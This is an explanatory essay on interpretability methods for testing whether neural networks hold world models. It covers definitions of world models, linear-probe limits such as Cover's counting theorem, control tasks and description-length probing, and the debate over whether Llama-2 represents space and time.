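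Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, point out that the theorem also doesn't cover noisy measurements or tell us which past measurements are best to use. They trained small networks to predict noisy measurements of one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and probed for the other two. Some of the networks were transformers, the family that includes GPT, and others were state-space models, which keep a running summary of past inputs. Before any training, the state-space models encoded the hidden variables better than the transformers did, and both kinds improved as they trained. A probe's success on such networks is thus due partly to their design and partly to training. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, also found that single-layer transformers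 can reconstruct the state from past measurements, given enough measurements and enough dimensions.

It is harder to say whether the sentiment neuron is learned. The class that matches "single units" would be "single characters of the input". The neuron passes this very weak comparison easily, because no single character reveals a reviewer's mood. Radford and colleagues also report that a linear classifier using only the short phrases in a review was right for 91.87% of the IMDB reviews, almost as often as the neuron. The gap was wider on single sentences about films, where a classifier of this type scored 79.4% and the network's full set of units scored 86.9%. The network had probably learned something that phrases alone don't provide, although this made little difference on long reviews.

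Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that simple functions on two different spaces can be hard to compare. In such cases they suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether an equally simple probe still works, an idea they take from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

A model can also be trivial because of the output. If researchers train a network to classify sentiment, we should expect its activations to encode sentiment. This definition calls a world model "emergent" if no simple function of the output recovers it, that is, if there is no simple h with h ∘ f₂ = g. (Other papers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) Suppose a network on the grid outputs the colour of the flag in the walker's quadrant. The colour identifies the quadrant, so a model of the quadrant is not emergent. The sentiment neuron comes closer to meeting this condition, because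 the next character of a review usually reveals very little about the writer's mood.

### Whether the network uses the model

The rest of the network might not use the activations that the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model "causally complete" if there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂, which means that the model's state determines the whole output. They think researchers can find complete models in networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but probably never in ChatGPT. A complete model need not be interesting. For example, the quadrant is causally complete for a network that uses it to predict the four flags, but it is not emergent.

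Larger networks can be tested against a partial version of the definition. Researchers choose an aspect A of the output and a function h that extracts it, then require that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. A must vary from case to case, since otherwise a constant φ₂ would satisfy the equation. For the sentiment neuron, A is the tone of the text the network writes. When Radford and colleagues held the neuron at 1 throughout, the network wrote positive reviews. When they held it at −1, it wrote negative ones, though some of these also contained positive sentences. The equation fits this experiment only loosely, because f₂ produces one character at a time and a single character has no tone.

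Researchers should check these equations on unusual activations as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a network stores two copies of a game board, a probe reads the first copy, and the later layers use only the second. In every real game the copies agree, so the probe's reading predicts the output perfectly even though the output doesn't depend on the first copy. To discover this, a researcher has to change the first copy alone, which creates activations that no real game would produce. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the causal equation outside the range of f₁. They also point out that in a transformer, Z should include the activations at every position in a layer. If a researcher edits only the last position, later layers can still get the old information from the other positions.

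A world model is "local" if the equations hold only for a subset W′ of the world's states. An example comes from Li, Nye and Andreas, who adapted language models to text adventures and to instructions about beakers of coloured liquid. There is no evidence that the representations they found explain anything about how the models process other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

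Of all these conditions, only the basic equation is directly about accuracy.

| Verdict | What it implies about accuracy | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Basic equation holds exactly | Exact recovery of the states in M, but only restricted accuracy about W if M omits anything | Whatever M omits, and the rules of change |
| Basic equation holds approximately | Approximate accuracy on the author's measure of error | Whether the errors fall on the cases that matter |
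| Learned or emergent | Nothing further | How f₁ works out the state |
| Causally complete | Nothing further | Whether M would be enough for a different task |
| Causal for one aspect of the output | Nothing further | What determines the rest of the output |
| Local | Limits any claim of accuracy to W′ | Every state outside W′ |

How f₁ works out the state can matter a great deal. Suppose a program stores the correct board for many Othello games and calculates the legal moves from the stored board. If it stores the board in a suitable format, a linear probe can read it. The colours of the discs are not a linear function of the moves, the legal moves don't determine the whole board, and the program clearly uses the board. The program therefore meets every condition for its stored games, although it is much like the table that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to exclude. Their tic-tac-toe program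 fails only because its output is the board itself, so its model is not emergent. To exclude the Othello program, we would have to test it on games it has not stored.

### How close is close enough

Real networks almost never satisfy an equation exactly. In an appendix, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that the definition still applies if the equations hold closely enough, and that how close is enough depends on context. They consider a probe that does much better than chance but is far from perfect to be reasonable evidence that a network has learned more than superficial statistics. They add that such a network may combine a world model with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

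A looser standard makes the basic equation easier to satisfy, because more probes are close enough. It also makes the "learned" and "emergent" conditions harder to meet, because they require that no simple function of the input or output comes close. Under strict equality, a function of the input that agreed with the probe in 99.9% of cases would not match it, so the model would still count as "learned".

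In the beaker task, whether the network has a learned world model depends on the threshold for a good approximation. The language model is given what each beaker contains at the start, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix. In the experiments of Li, Nye and Andreas, a probe on the model BART got the final contents right for 75.0% of beakers. A baseline that assumes the contents never change, and so uses only the first few lines of the input, was right for 62.7%. If we accept anything above 60% as a good approximation, both the probe and the baseline pass, so the world model is not learned. With a threshold of 70%, only the probe passes, so the world model is learned. With a threshold of 80%, neither passes, so there is no world model. The answer would change again if we scored whole situations, because the probe got all the beakers right at once in only 7.6% of cases.

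Anyone who reports a world model under this definition should therefore choose the measure of error, the threshold, and the classes of simple functions in advance, although the definition does not require it.

### Stricter definitions

In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) proposes the scale from maps to orreries to simulators and treats being a model as a matter of degree. The degree depends on which questions a model can be used to answer and how much work it leaves to the user. For example, an orrery's gears fix the orbits, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places requires a simulator, which needs much more computation and a more complicated set-up. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell asks who the user is when the model is inside a network. In the equations above, f₂ has the user's role.

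The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg counts maps as world models. Requiring an orrery would exclude a network that recomputes the board from the full list of moves at every turn and cannot advance a board to its next state. Requiring a simulator would also exclude networks that can only apply familiar rules. Andreas places language models between maps and orreries. Researchers can edit a model's activations so that it treats Sundar Pichai as the chief executive of Apple, but its representation of Google does not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else. Such a representation could still meet the partial causal condition, because the edit has a predictable effect on one aspect of the output.

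Other authors require rules for change. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) excludes static representations and requires an internal state that evolves over time and reflects the consequences of actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state a similar demand in equations. Let s be the state of the world, a an action, z the network's encoding of what it has observed, and f̂ its learned rule for predicting the next encoding. Once the network has seen enough observations, they call the model "faithful" if it meets two conditions:

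- **Correct change.** f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}, so predicting the next encoding gives the same result as letting the world move and then encoding it.
- **No lost states.** Two encodings are the same only if the states of the world are the same.

The sentiment neuron is not faithful, because it gives the same reading for many different situations. The quadrant system fails both conditions, because it merges cells and because a quadrant and a step don't determine the next quadrant. The system that swaps neighbouring rows could pass, because it gives each row its own label and could learn rules that suit the labels, such as that a step south from "2" leads to "1". Faithfulness therefore means recovering the states and rules exactly, up to a change of labels. Unlike Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, this one doesn't limit how complicated the relabelling can be.

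Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider simulated a cart that must swing up and balance a pole, and gave a planner the cart's true state but added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes for the state kept an R² of 1 even as control of the cart got worse. They then tested three designs of learned world model on simple control tasks, and none solved the tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. For one design, TD-MPC2, they removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone. Performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks when the system had learned from images, so the removed parts must have been compensating for poor dynamics. All three designs have a separate component for f̂, but a language model doesn't, so researchers would have to find its rules before they could apply this definition.

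Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, instead define a world model in terms of the process that generates the data. They assume that hidden variables z produce each observation x = ψ(z), where ψ is an invertible, non-linear function. A representation Φ learns the world model if Φ(x) = T(z) for every z that can occur, where T is a simple transformation, such as a linear one. In a later post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, Zhang describes a world model as an "inverse" of real observations.

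This is a form of exact recovery, so it excludes every model that is local or only roughly right. It also excludes the sentiment neuron, because a reviewer's mood is only one of the many things that determine the text. On the grid, encoding the row and the diagonal is as good as encoding the row and the column, since each pair is a linear function of the other. Like the first definition's basic equation, this condition doesn't require the network to use the representation or to have any rules for how the world changes.

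Because ψ is assumed to be invertible, the hidden variables z must determine the walker's whole path. The walker's cell alone therefore can't be z, since going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north. Likewise, in Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A network that encoded the board perfectly but did not encode the order of the moves would satisfy the basic equation of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg but not meet this definition.

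A network can succeed in training without recovering z, because other hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask what a network would learn if it always preferred simple solutions. They treat all variables as strings of +1s and −1s and write each function as a sum of products. A function's complexity is the largest number of variables in any product. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂, which has a complexity of 2.

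Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task, solving it directly is never more complex than first recovering the hidden variables z. But if there are unlimited tasks, and simple functions of z are more common among them than chance would produce, the simplest overall solution recovers z exactly, apart from the order and signs of the variables. The proof requires a small share of tasks in which hidden variables are themselves the correct output, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need such tasks. Where they are needed, the recovered model may not be emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because the network has been directly trained to output the hidden variables.

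## Mathematical reasons why some probes must succeed

Most of the definitions above limit the mapping from activations to world states, usually to simple functions. Without some limit, researchers can be certain before they run the experiment that they will find a match. Philosophers met the same problem in the 1920s, in a debate about how much physics can reveal about the world.

### Newman's objection to Russell

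In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. For example, if we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes form a series of some kind, but not what the causes are like. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman objected that knowing only the structure would be almost no knowledge at all.

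Two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a group of people and a drawing with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two who know each other. Suppose four people form a ring, so that each knows two of the others and the drawing is a square. The claim that acquaintance among four particular people has this structure could be false, because they might know each other in a different pattern.

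Now suppose they claim only that some relation among the four people has this structure. We can write the names at the corners of a square in any order and call two people "related" if a side joins their corners. The claim is therefore true of any four people, and we learn from it only how many there are. Newman raised the same objection to Russell, arguing that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

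The claim that some mapping exists from a network's activations to the states of the world is almost as empty. Suppose a program gives every Othello transcript its own list of 512 random numbers. A mapping from these lists to the correct boards exists, because we could write out a table that pairs each list with its board. In general, let h(x) be the activations for input x and s(x) the true state. A function g with g(h(x)) = s(x) for every x exists whenever inputs with different states have different activations. The random program meets this condition, and so would almost any network that preserves its input.

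The usual reply in both debates is to limit which relations or mappings count. Newman considered counting only "real" relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, which are just lists of pairs. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and looked for a relation that links a to each of the others but links no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" does this without being a mere list. The limit therefore excludes too little, and Newman saw no way to say which relations were "important" if we know nothing else about them. He concluded that we must already understand the relation in question. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could have accepted this, because he thought that we perceive some relations directly.

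Later philosophers proposed counting only natural or causally significant relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), William Demopoulos replied that a theory can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Using only linear probes raises a similar worry, since a network may use a code that is not linear. But researchers are better placed than Russell was, because they can inspect the network. Its later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, which is a reason to care about what a weighted sum can recover.

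### Counting what a linear probe can fit

Newman also pointed out that restricting the allowed relations is useless without evidence that the restriction rules out some structures. For linear probes, we can calculate how much it rules out from Thomas Cover's 1965 count of the labellings that a linear rule can reproduce.

Take p points in N dimensions and label each one "yes" or "no", which can be done in 2ᵖ ways. A linear rule answers "yes" if a weighted sum of the coordinates is positive. For points in general position, Cover and Efron give the exact number of labellings that some linear rule can reproduce. In the notation used here, it is

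C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. "General position" excludes coincidences, such as three points on one line in a plane. If the rule also has a constant, like the b in a linear probe, N is one more than the number of coordinates.

For four points in a plane and a rule with a constant, N is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, then in the two exceptions one diagonal pair is labelled "yes" and the other "no", and no straight line can separate the two pairs.

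Some language models have 4,096 activations per position at each layer. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives these results for N = 4,096:

| Number of points | Share of labellings that a linear rule can fit |
|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* also gives the values for the larger numbers. The share falls from nearly all to almost none around p = 2N, and the fall becomes sharper, relative to N, as N grows.

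A perfect fit to a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence about such a network, because the probe would probably fit labels from coin tosses just as well. The same is true of probes that predict quantities. If the activation vectors for 4,096 cities are linearly independent, a linear probe can match the cities' latitudes exactly, even if we shuffle the latitudes among the cities.

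Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make a related point about the word counts that contain a rough model of geography. Each word's full list of counts is so long that some linear function of it will almost certainly fit any world model of moderate size. A fit is more interesting if it still holds after the list is compressed to a few dimensions.

### What testing on new cases rules out

Held-out testing answers this objection well. If we train a probe on labels from coin tosses and then toss coins for 1,000 new cases, the probe should get about 500 right. The chance of its getting 600 or more right is less than one in a billion. A high score on new cases therefore shows that the activations have some regular connection with the labels.

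The test cases must not also appear in the training data, however. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, so the same early positions occur in many games. If we split the data by game, a probe can memorise these positions in training and then be tested on them again. The same problem arises with words, since most words in a test text also occur in the training text.

Even with a clean split between training and test games, the regular connection the probe finds may already have been present in the network's input. A flexible probe may also do much of the calculation itself. Held-out testing can't rule out either possibility, because a correct calculation of the board from the moves also works on new games.

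### Activations cannot hold more than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the first of these problems into a theorem. Let S be a sentence, T a property such as a word's part of speech, and h(S) the network's activations for the whole sentence. Processing can't add information about T, so

I(T; h(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, as in Harding's first condition. Suppose also that no two sentences produce the same activations. We could then recover the sentence from the activations in principle, so the activations can't have less information about T than the sentence does. The two quantities must be equal.

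The assumption is mild, since two long lists of numbers are very unlikely to match exactly. It would hold for most untrained networks and for the program that gives every Othello transcript a random list. An unlimited probe with unlimited data would do equally well on all of them. Its score would measure how fully the sentence determines the property, so we would learn nothing about the network from it.

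If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a better probe always gives a better estimate, because any probe's errors make the estimate too low. This conflicts with the common advice to use simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no real difference between saying that the representation encodes the property and saying that the probe learned the task.

They tried this with the language model BERT in eleven languages, using the best probes they could train. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of its context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five languages. It provided more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

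In the other six languages, the estimates for parts of speech were lower for BERT than for the baseline. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's activations also determine which word is present. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data. So even these probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract.

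The main objection to the argument is that researchers should care about how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted Othello transcript has the same information as the original, but a small probe couldn't read the board from it, and neither could the next layer of a network. If a network turns moves into a board that its later layers can easily read, it has done something useful without adding any information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that studying ease of extraction is a reasonable aim, but they complain that nobody had defined it properly and that the number of layers in a probe is too crude a measure.

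*Conditional probing* (2021) defines a measure of the information that a given family of probes can use, counting only what the activations add to a baseline. This quantity can increase as a network processes its input, whereas mutual information cannot. With the input layers of the language models ELMo and RoBERTa as the baseline, the additional information about parts of speech remained accessible in much deeper layers than earlier measurements had suggested. For Othello, the natural baseline would be the list of moves. The measure would then turn the requirement that a world model be learned into a matter of degree, though the result would still depend on the family of probes.

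### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they tested probes that predict parts of speech in newspaper text from ELMo's activations. The control task assigns each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The table gives the probes' scores on both tasks, measured on held-out text, and the gap between them, called selectivity.

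| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The results also show that held-out testing does little to rule out memorising when the same words appear in training and test data.

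A probe can succeed on random tags only if the activations reveal which word is present, so its score depends partly on the network, but the method assumes that it depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, the probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which should make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be bad at memorising, given that people learn much of a language by memorising its words.

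*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This seems too strong. On the grid, a network might only count the steps in each direction. A linear probe could find the row from those counts, but it would fail to predict random labels assigned to whole walks, as long as few walks recurred. The probe's selectivity would then be high even though the network had not worked out the row.

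Othello has a similar problem. Positions from the middle of a game almost never recur, so no probe could learn a random label for each position, and every probe that found the board would look selective. The control has to match the suspected shortcut. For predictions of quantities such as latitude, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the error on shuffled values. This shows that the probe has found something, but doesn't identify what it found.

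*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a more careful design. Its probes predict whether transplanting activations from a point in a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at that position but breaks every other connection between activations and labels.

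All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position alone can't explain these margins, but something else that varies within a position might, such as the difficulty of the problem.

### The length of a message

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. The message also needs extra bits because Bob doesn't have the trained probe.

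In the "online" version, the procedure is as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe's probabilities to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until Bob has every label.

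When a pattern is easy to learn, each label soon takes only a few bits to send, so the message is short. The "variational" version instead directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't use context. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The variational message was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, and the online version gave a similar gap. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

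*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, still uses this method. It clearly improves on accuracy, but the network that counts steps would pass this test too. The row is a simple function of the counts, so a probe needs few examples to learn it and the message is short. To detect this, researchers would also have to compute the message length for the raw input.

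### Accuracy against complexity

Choosing a single level of complexity for a probe may be a mistake. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against their complexity. In one version, they measure complexity by how well a probe of the same design memorises training data with shuffled labels. They keep each probe for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and score the representation by the area under the resulting curve.

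The curves show that, when the size of the probe's weights was limited, very simple probes did best with a representation that identifies each word but contains no information about its context. BERT clearly contains more grammar than this representation does. The result is misleading because parts of speech are too easy a target: looking up each English word's usual tag in the training data is right 86% of the time.

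Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore recommend probing for harder targets. When the target was the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, the score was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText (0.25 against 0.27), perhaps because the data set is very small.

The ranking can change with the measure of complexity, and many measures exist. The message-length method has the same weakness, because its variational version depends on which weights it gives short descriptions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unlimited mappings can match any network to any algorithm, and concludes that without assuming linearity there is no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

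### Untrained networks

Another remedy is to keep the same probe and compare the network with an untrained copy, as in the Othello work. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe found parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy in ELMo's second layer and 96.3% in an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy alone, training the layers above the word vectors seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on the untrained network was probably relying more on which word was present.

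Random layers do well partly because they mix information from neighbouring words into each position without destroying it. They can also expand the input into more dimensions, and Cover's formula shows that a linear rule can fit more labellings when there are more dimensions. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that the advantage of trained networks over random ones was much clearer when the probe was trained on fewer examples.

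The length of Voita and Titov's messages also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. For parts of speech in ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the online message was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the untrained one. However, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the untrained network's second layer had a slightly shorter variational message, although its online message was longer.

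These "untrained" networks kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison shows only what training added in the higher layers. A fully random network is an easier baseline to beat. A trained network can beat either baseline by learning something other than the model in question. On the grid, if a network learned only the quadrant, a probe could identify the exact cell 25% of the time. That network could easily beat an untrained copy whose probe did little better than the 6.25% expected from guessing.

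## Decoding places, dates and truth values from language models

A probe trained on a language model's activations could predict latitude and longitude very well even if the model encoded only which country each place is in. Such a model would have no map, and would be the real-world counterpart of the quadrant system. This possibility is central to the dispute over Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which makes the best-known claim that language models represent the world.

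### A map of the world from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, such as "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra", with a location or date for each. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 language models and recorded the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word). For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the location or date. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, making it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The table gives the scores on held-out names for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

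| List | Names | Probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

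The score for New York is probably low because many of the places, which include schools, churches and bridges, are obscure. For places worldwide, a non-linear probe did only slightly better (0.926), and the smallest Llama-2 model, with a tenth of the weights, reached 0.881. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though they acknowledged that a map is not a model of causes and effects.

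"Language Models Represent Space and Time" notes that a probe could predict approximate coordinates from a network that represents only which country each place is in. Suppose one direction in the activations marks places in France, another marks places in Brazil, and so on. A linear probe can give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Brazilian direction a weight of −10, so that it places everything in France at 46° north and everything in Brazil at 10° south. The probe would then have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

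Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and then applied the probe to that country's places. They measured error by rank, so the error for Lyon is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted location is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.164 without it. The probe usually got the direction of a missing country right but not its position. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). For New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing.

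Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has coordinates of its own, because a hierarchy of groups could also explain it. If the activations mark places as South American or Spanish-speaking, a probe trained without any Peruvian places could still put Peru near Bolivia and Chile.

A later forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, describes probes that predict where landmarks lie on a three-dimensional globe. This does little to settle whether the network has a model of the world, since a probe can assign each place a point on a globe as easily as a point on a flat map.

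### The same test on word vectors

One rival explanation is that the activations mostly reflect which words tend to appear together. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) gave the same test to static word vectors, which contain only this information. Methods such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name and the word order was lost.

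Barenholtz used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, the places worldwide and the historical figures, with the same type of probe and the same train-test split. The word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, depending on the method, and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for Llama-2-7B were 0.88 and 0.79. The language model is clearly better, but word associations alone account for about half of the variance. In 2021, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that the earlier models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than Word2Vec at locating cities.

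Comparing the vectors of place names with those of other words shows roughly how they encode location. Places further east have names closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "centred", while places further west have names closer to those of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". The names of southern places are closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Closeness to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

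Averaging gives two places called Washington the same vector, so part of Llama-2's advantage might come from working out which place a name refers to. To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table compares the systems on places that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

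| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², although their typical error is twice as large. Presumably, Pythia makes fewer moderate errors but more very large ones, which R² weights heavily. On year of death, the article vectors have nearly the same R² as Llama-2 (0.80 against 0.82), but their median error is 109 years, compared with 84 for Llama-2.

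Barenholtz points out that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The comparison still shows that fixed associations, once attached to the right place, are enough for a probe to reach most of the score it gets on a language model.

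### How much the country alone explains

To test how well a list of countries alone would do, Barenholtz took the true country of each test place and predicted the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's 0.88. A high R² on new names from familiar countries therefore can't show that a network has a map rather than just a list of countries, though it is enough to show that the network's activations reveal roughly where most places are.

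A map should also put places in the right order within a country. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, and correlated what was left. A list of countries scores 0 on this measure and a perfect map scores 1. On all the test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2's predictions within countries were so noisy that R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude when Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country.

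But the figure of 0.35 probably understates what the activations contain. A probe trained to minimise error over the whole world can reduce it most by sorting places into countries, so it may miss finer information. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from country membership, and trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe was useless for predicting coordinates overall, but its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the remainder shared with the static word vectors lowered these figures only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 encodes a fair amount about positions within countries that the word vectors don't provide. This information might be a map, or a longer list that includes provinces and regions as well as countries.

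The equivalent calculation for dates is less informative. Predicting the average year of death for each figure's true century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, but a network that encoded the right century for everyone would already have a rough timeline. By contrast, a network could encode that a place is in Peru without encoding where Peru is. Llama-2 hardly orders people within a century (a correlation of 0.12), which is unsurprising given its median error of 95 years.

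### Leaving out a whole continent

A list of countries doesn't show how they are arranged. If the activations had coordinates that a linear probe could read, a probe trained on the other continents should also work in the Americas. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and the probes failed on every representation. Across all the held-out places, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the same average position for every place. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out of training, Llama-2's median error there was about 27 degrees of latitude and 152 degrees of longitude.

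This fits well with Gurnee and Tegmark's results for single countries. A probe trained without Peru can still use what Peru has in common with its neighbours, but not if the training data leaves out the rest of the Americas too.

Llama-2 might still have a map despite this failure. The map might have a form that a linear probe can't extend to new regions. If the activations contained a place's three coordinates on a globe, for instance, longitude would not be a linear function of them, and a probe fitted to the other continents could make large errors in the Americas. This explanation works less well for latitude, which depends only on a place's height above the plane of the equator and is close to a linear function of that height outside the polar regions. A probe may also rely on the country directions because they are strong in its training data, and give too little weight to a weaker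 coordinate that would have worked in new regions.

The language models keep some advantage with dates. When Barenholtz left out blocks of years instead of continents, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the static vectors. Llama-2-7B was also the largest model in the comparison, and larger models may have a finer map or give better results when continents are left out. Barenholtz claims only that word associations would also produce high decoding accuracy and success on new names, not that language models lack world models. The comparison doesn't cover evidence that a model uses the information, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that fixing the activity of one neuron in Llama-2-7B can change the decade it predicts for a song.

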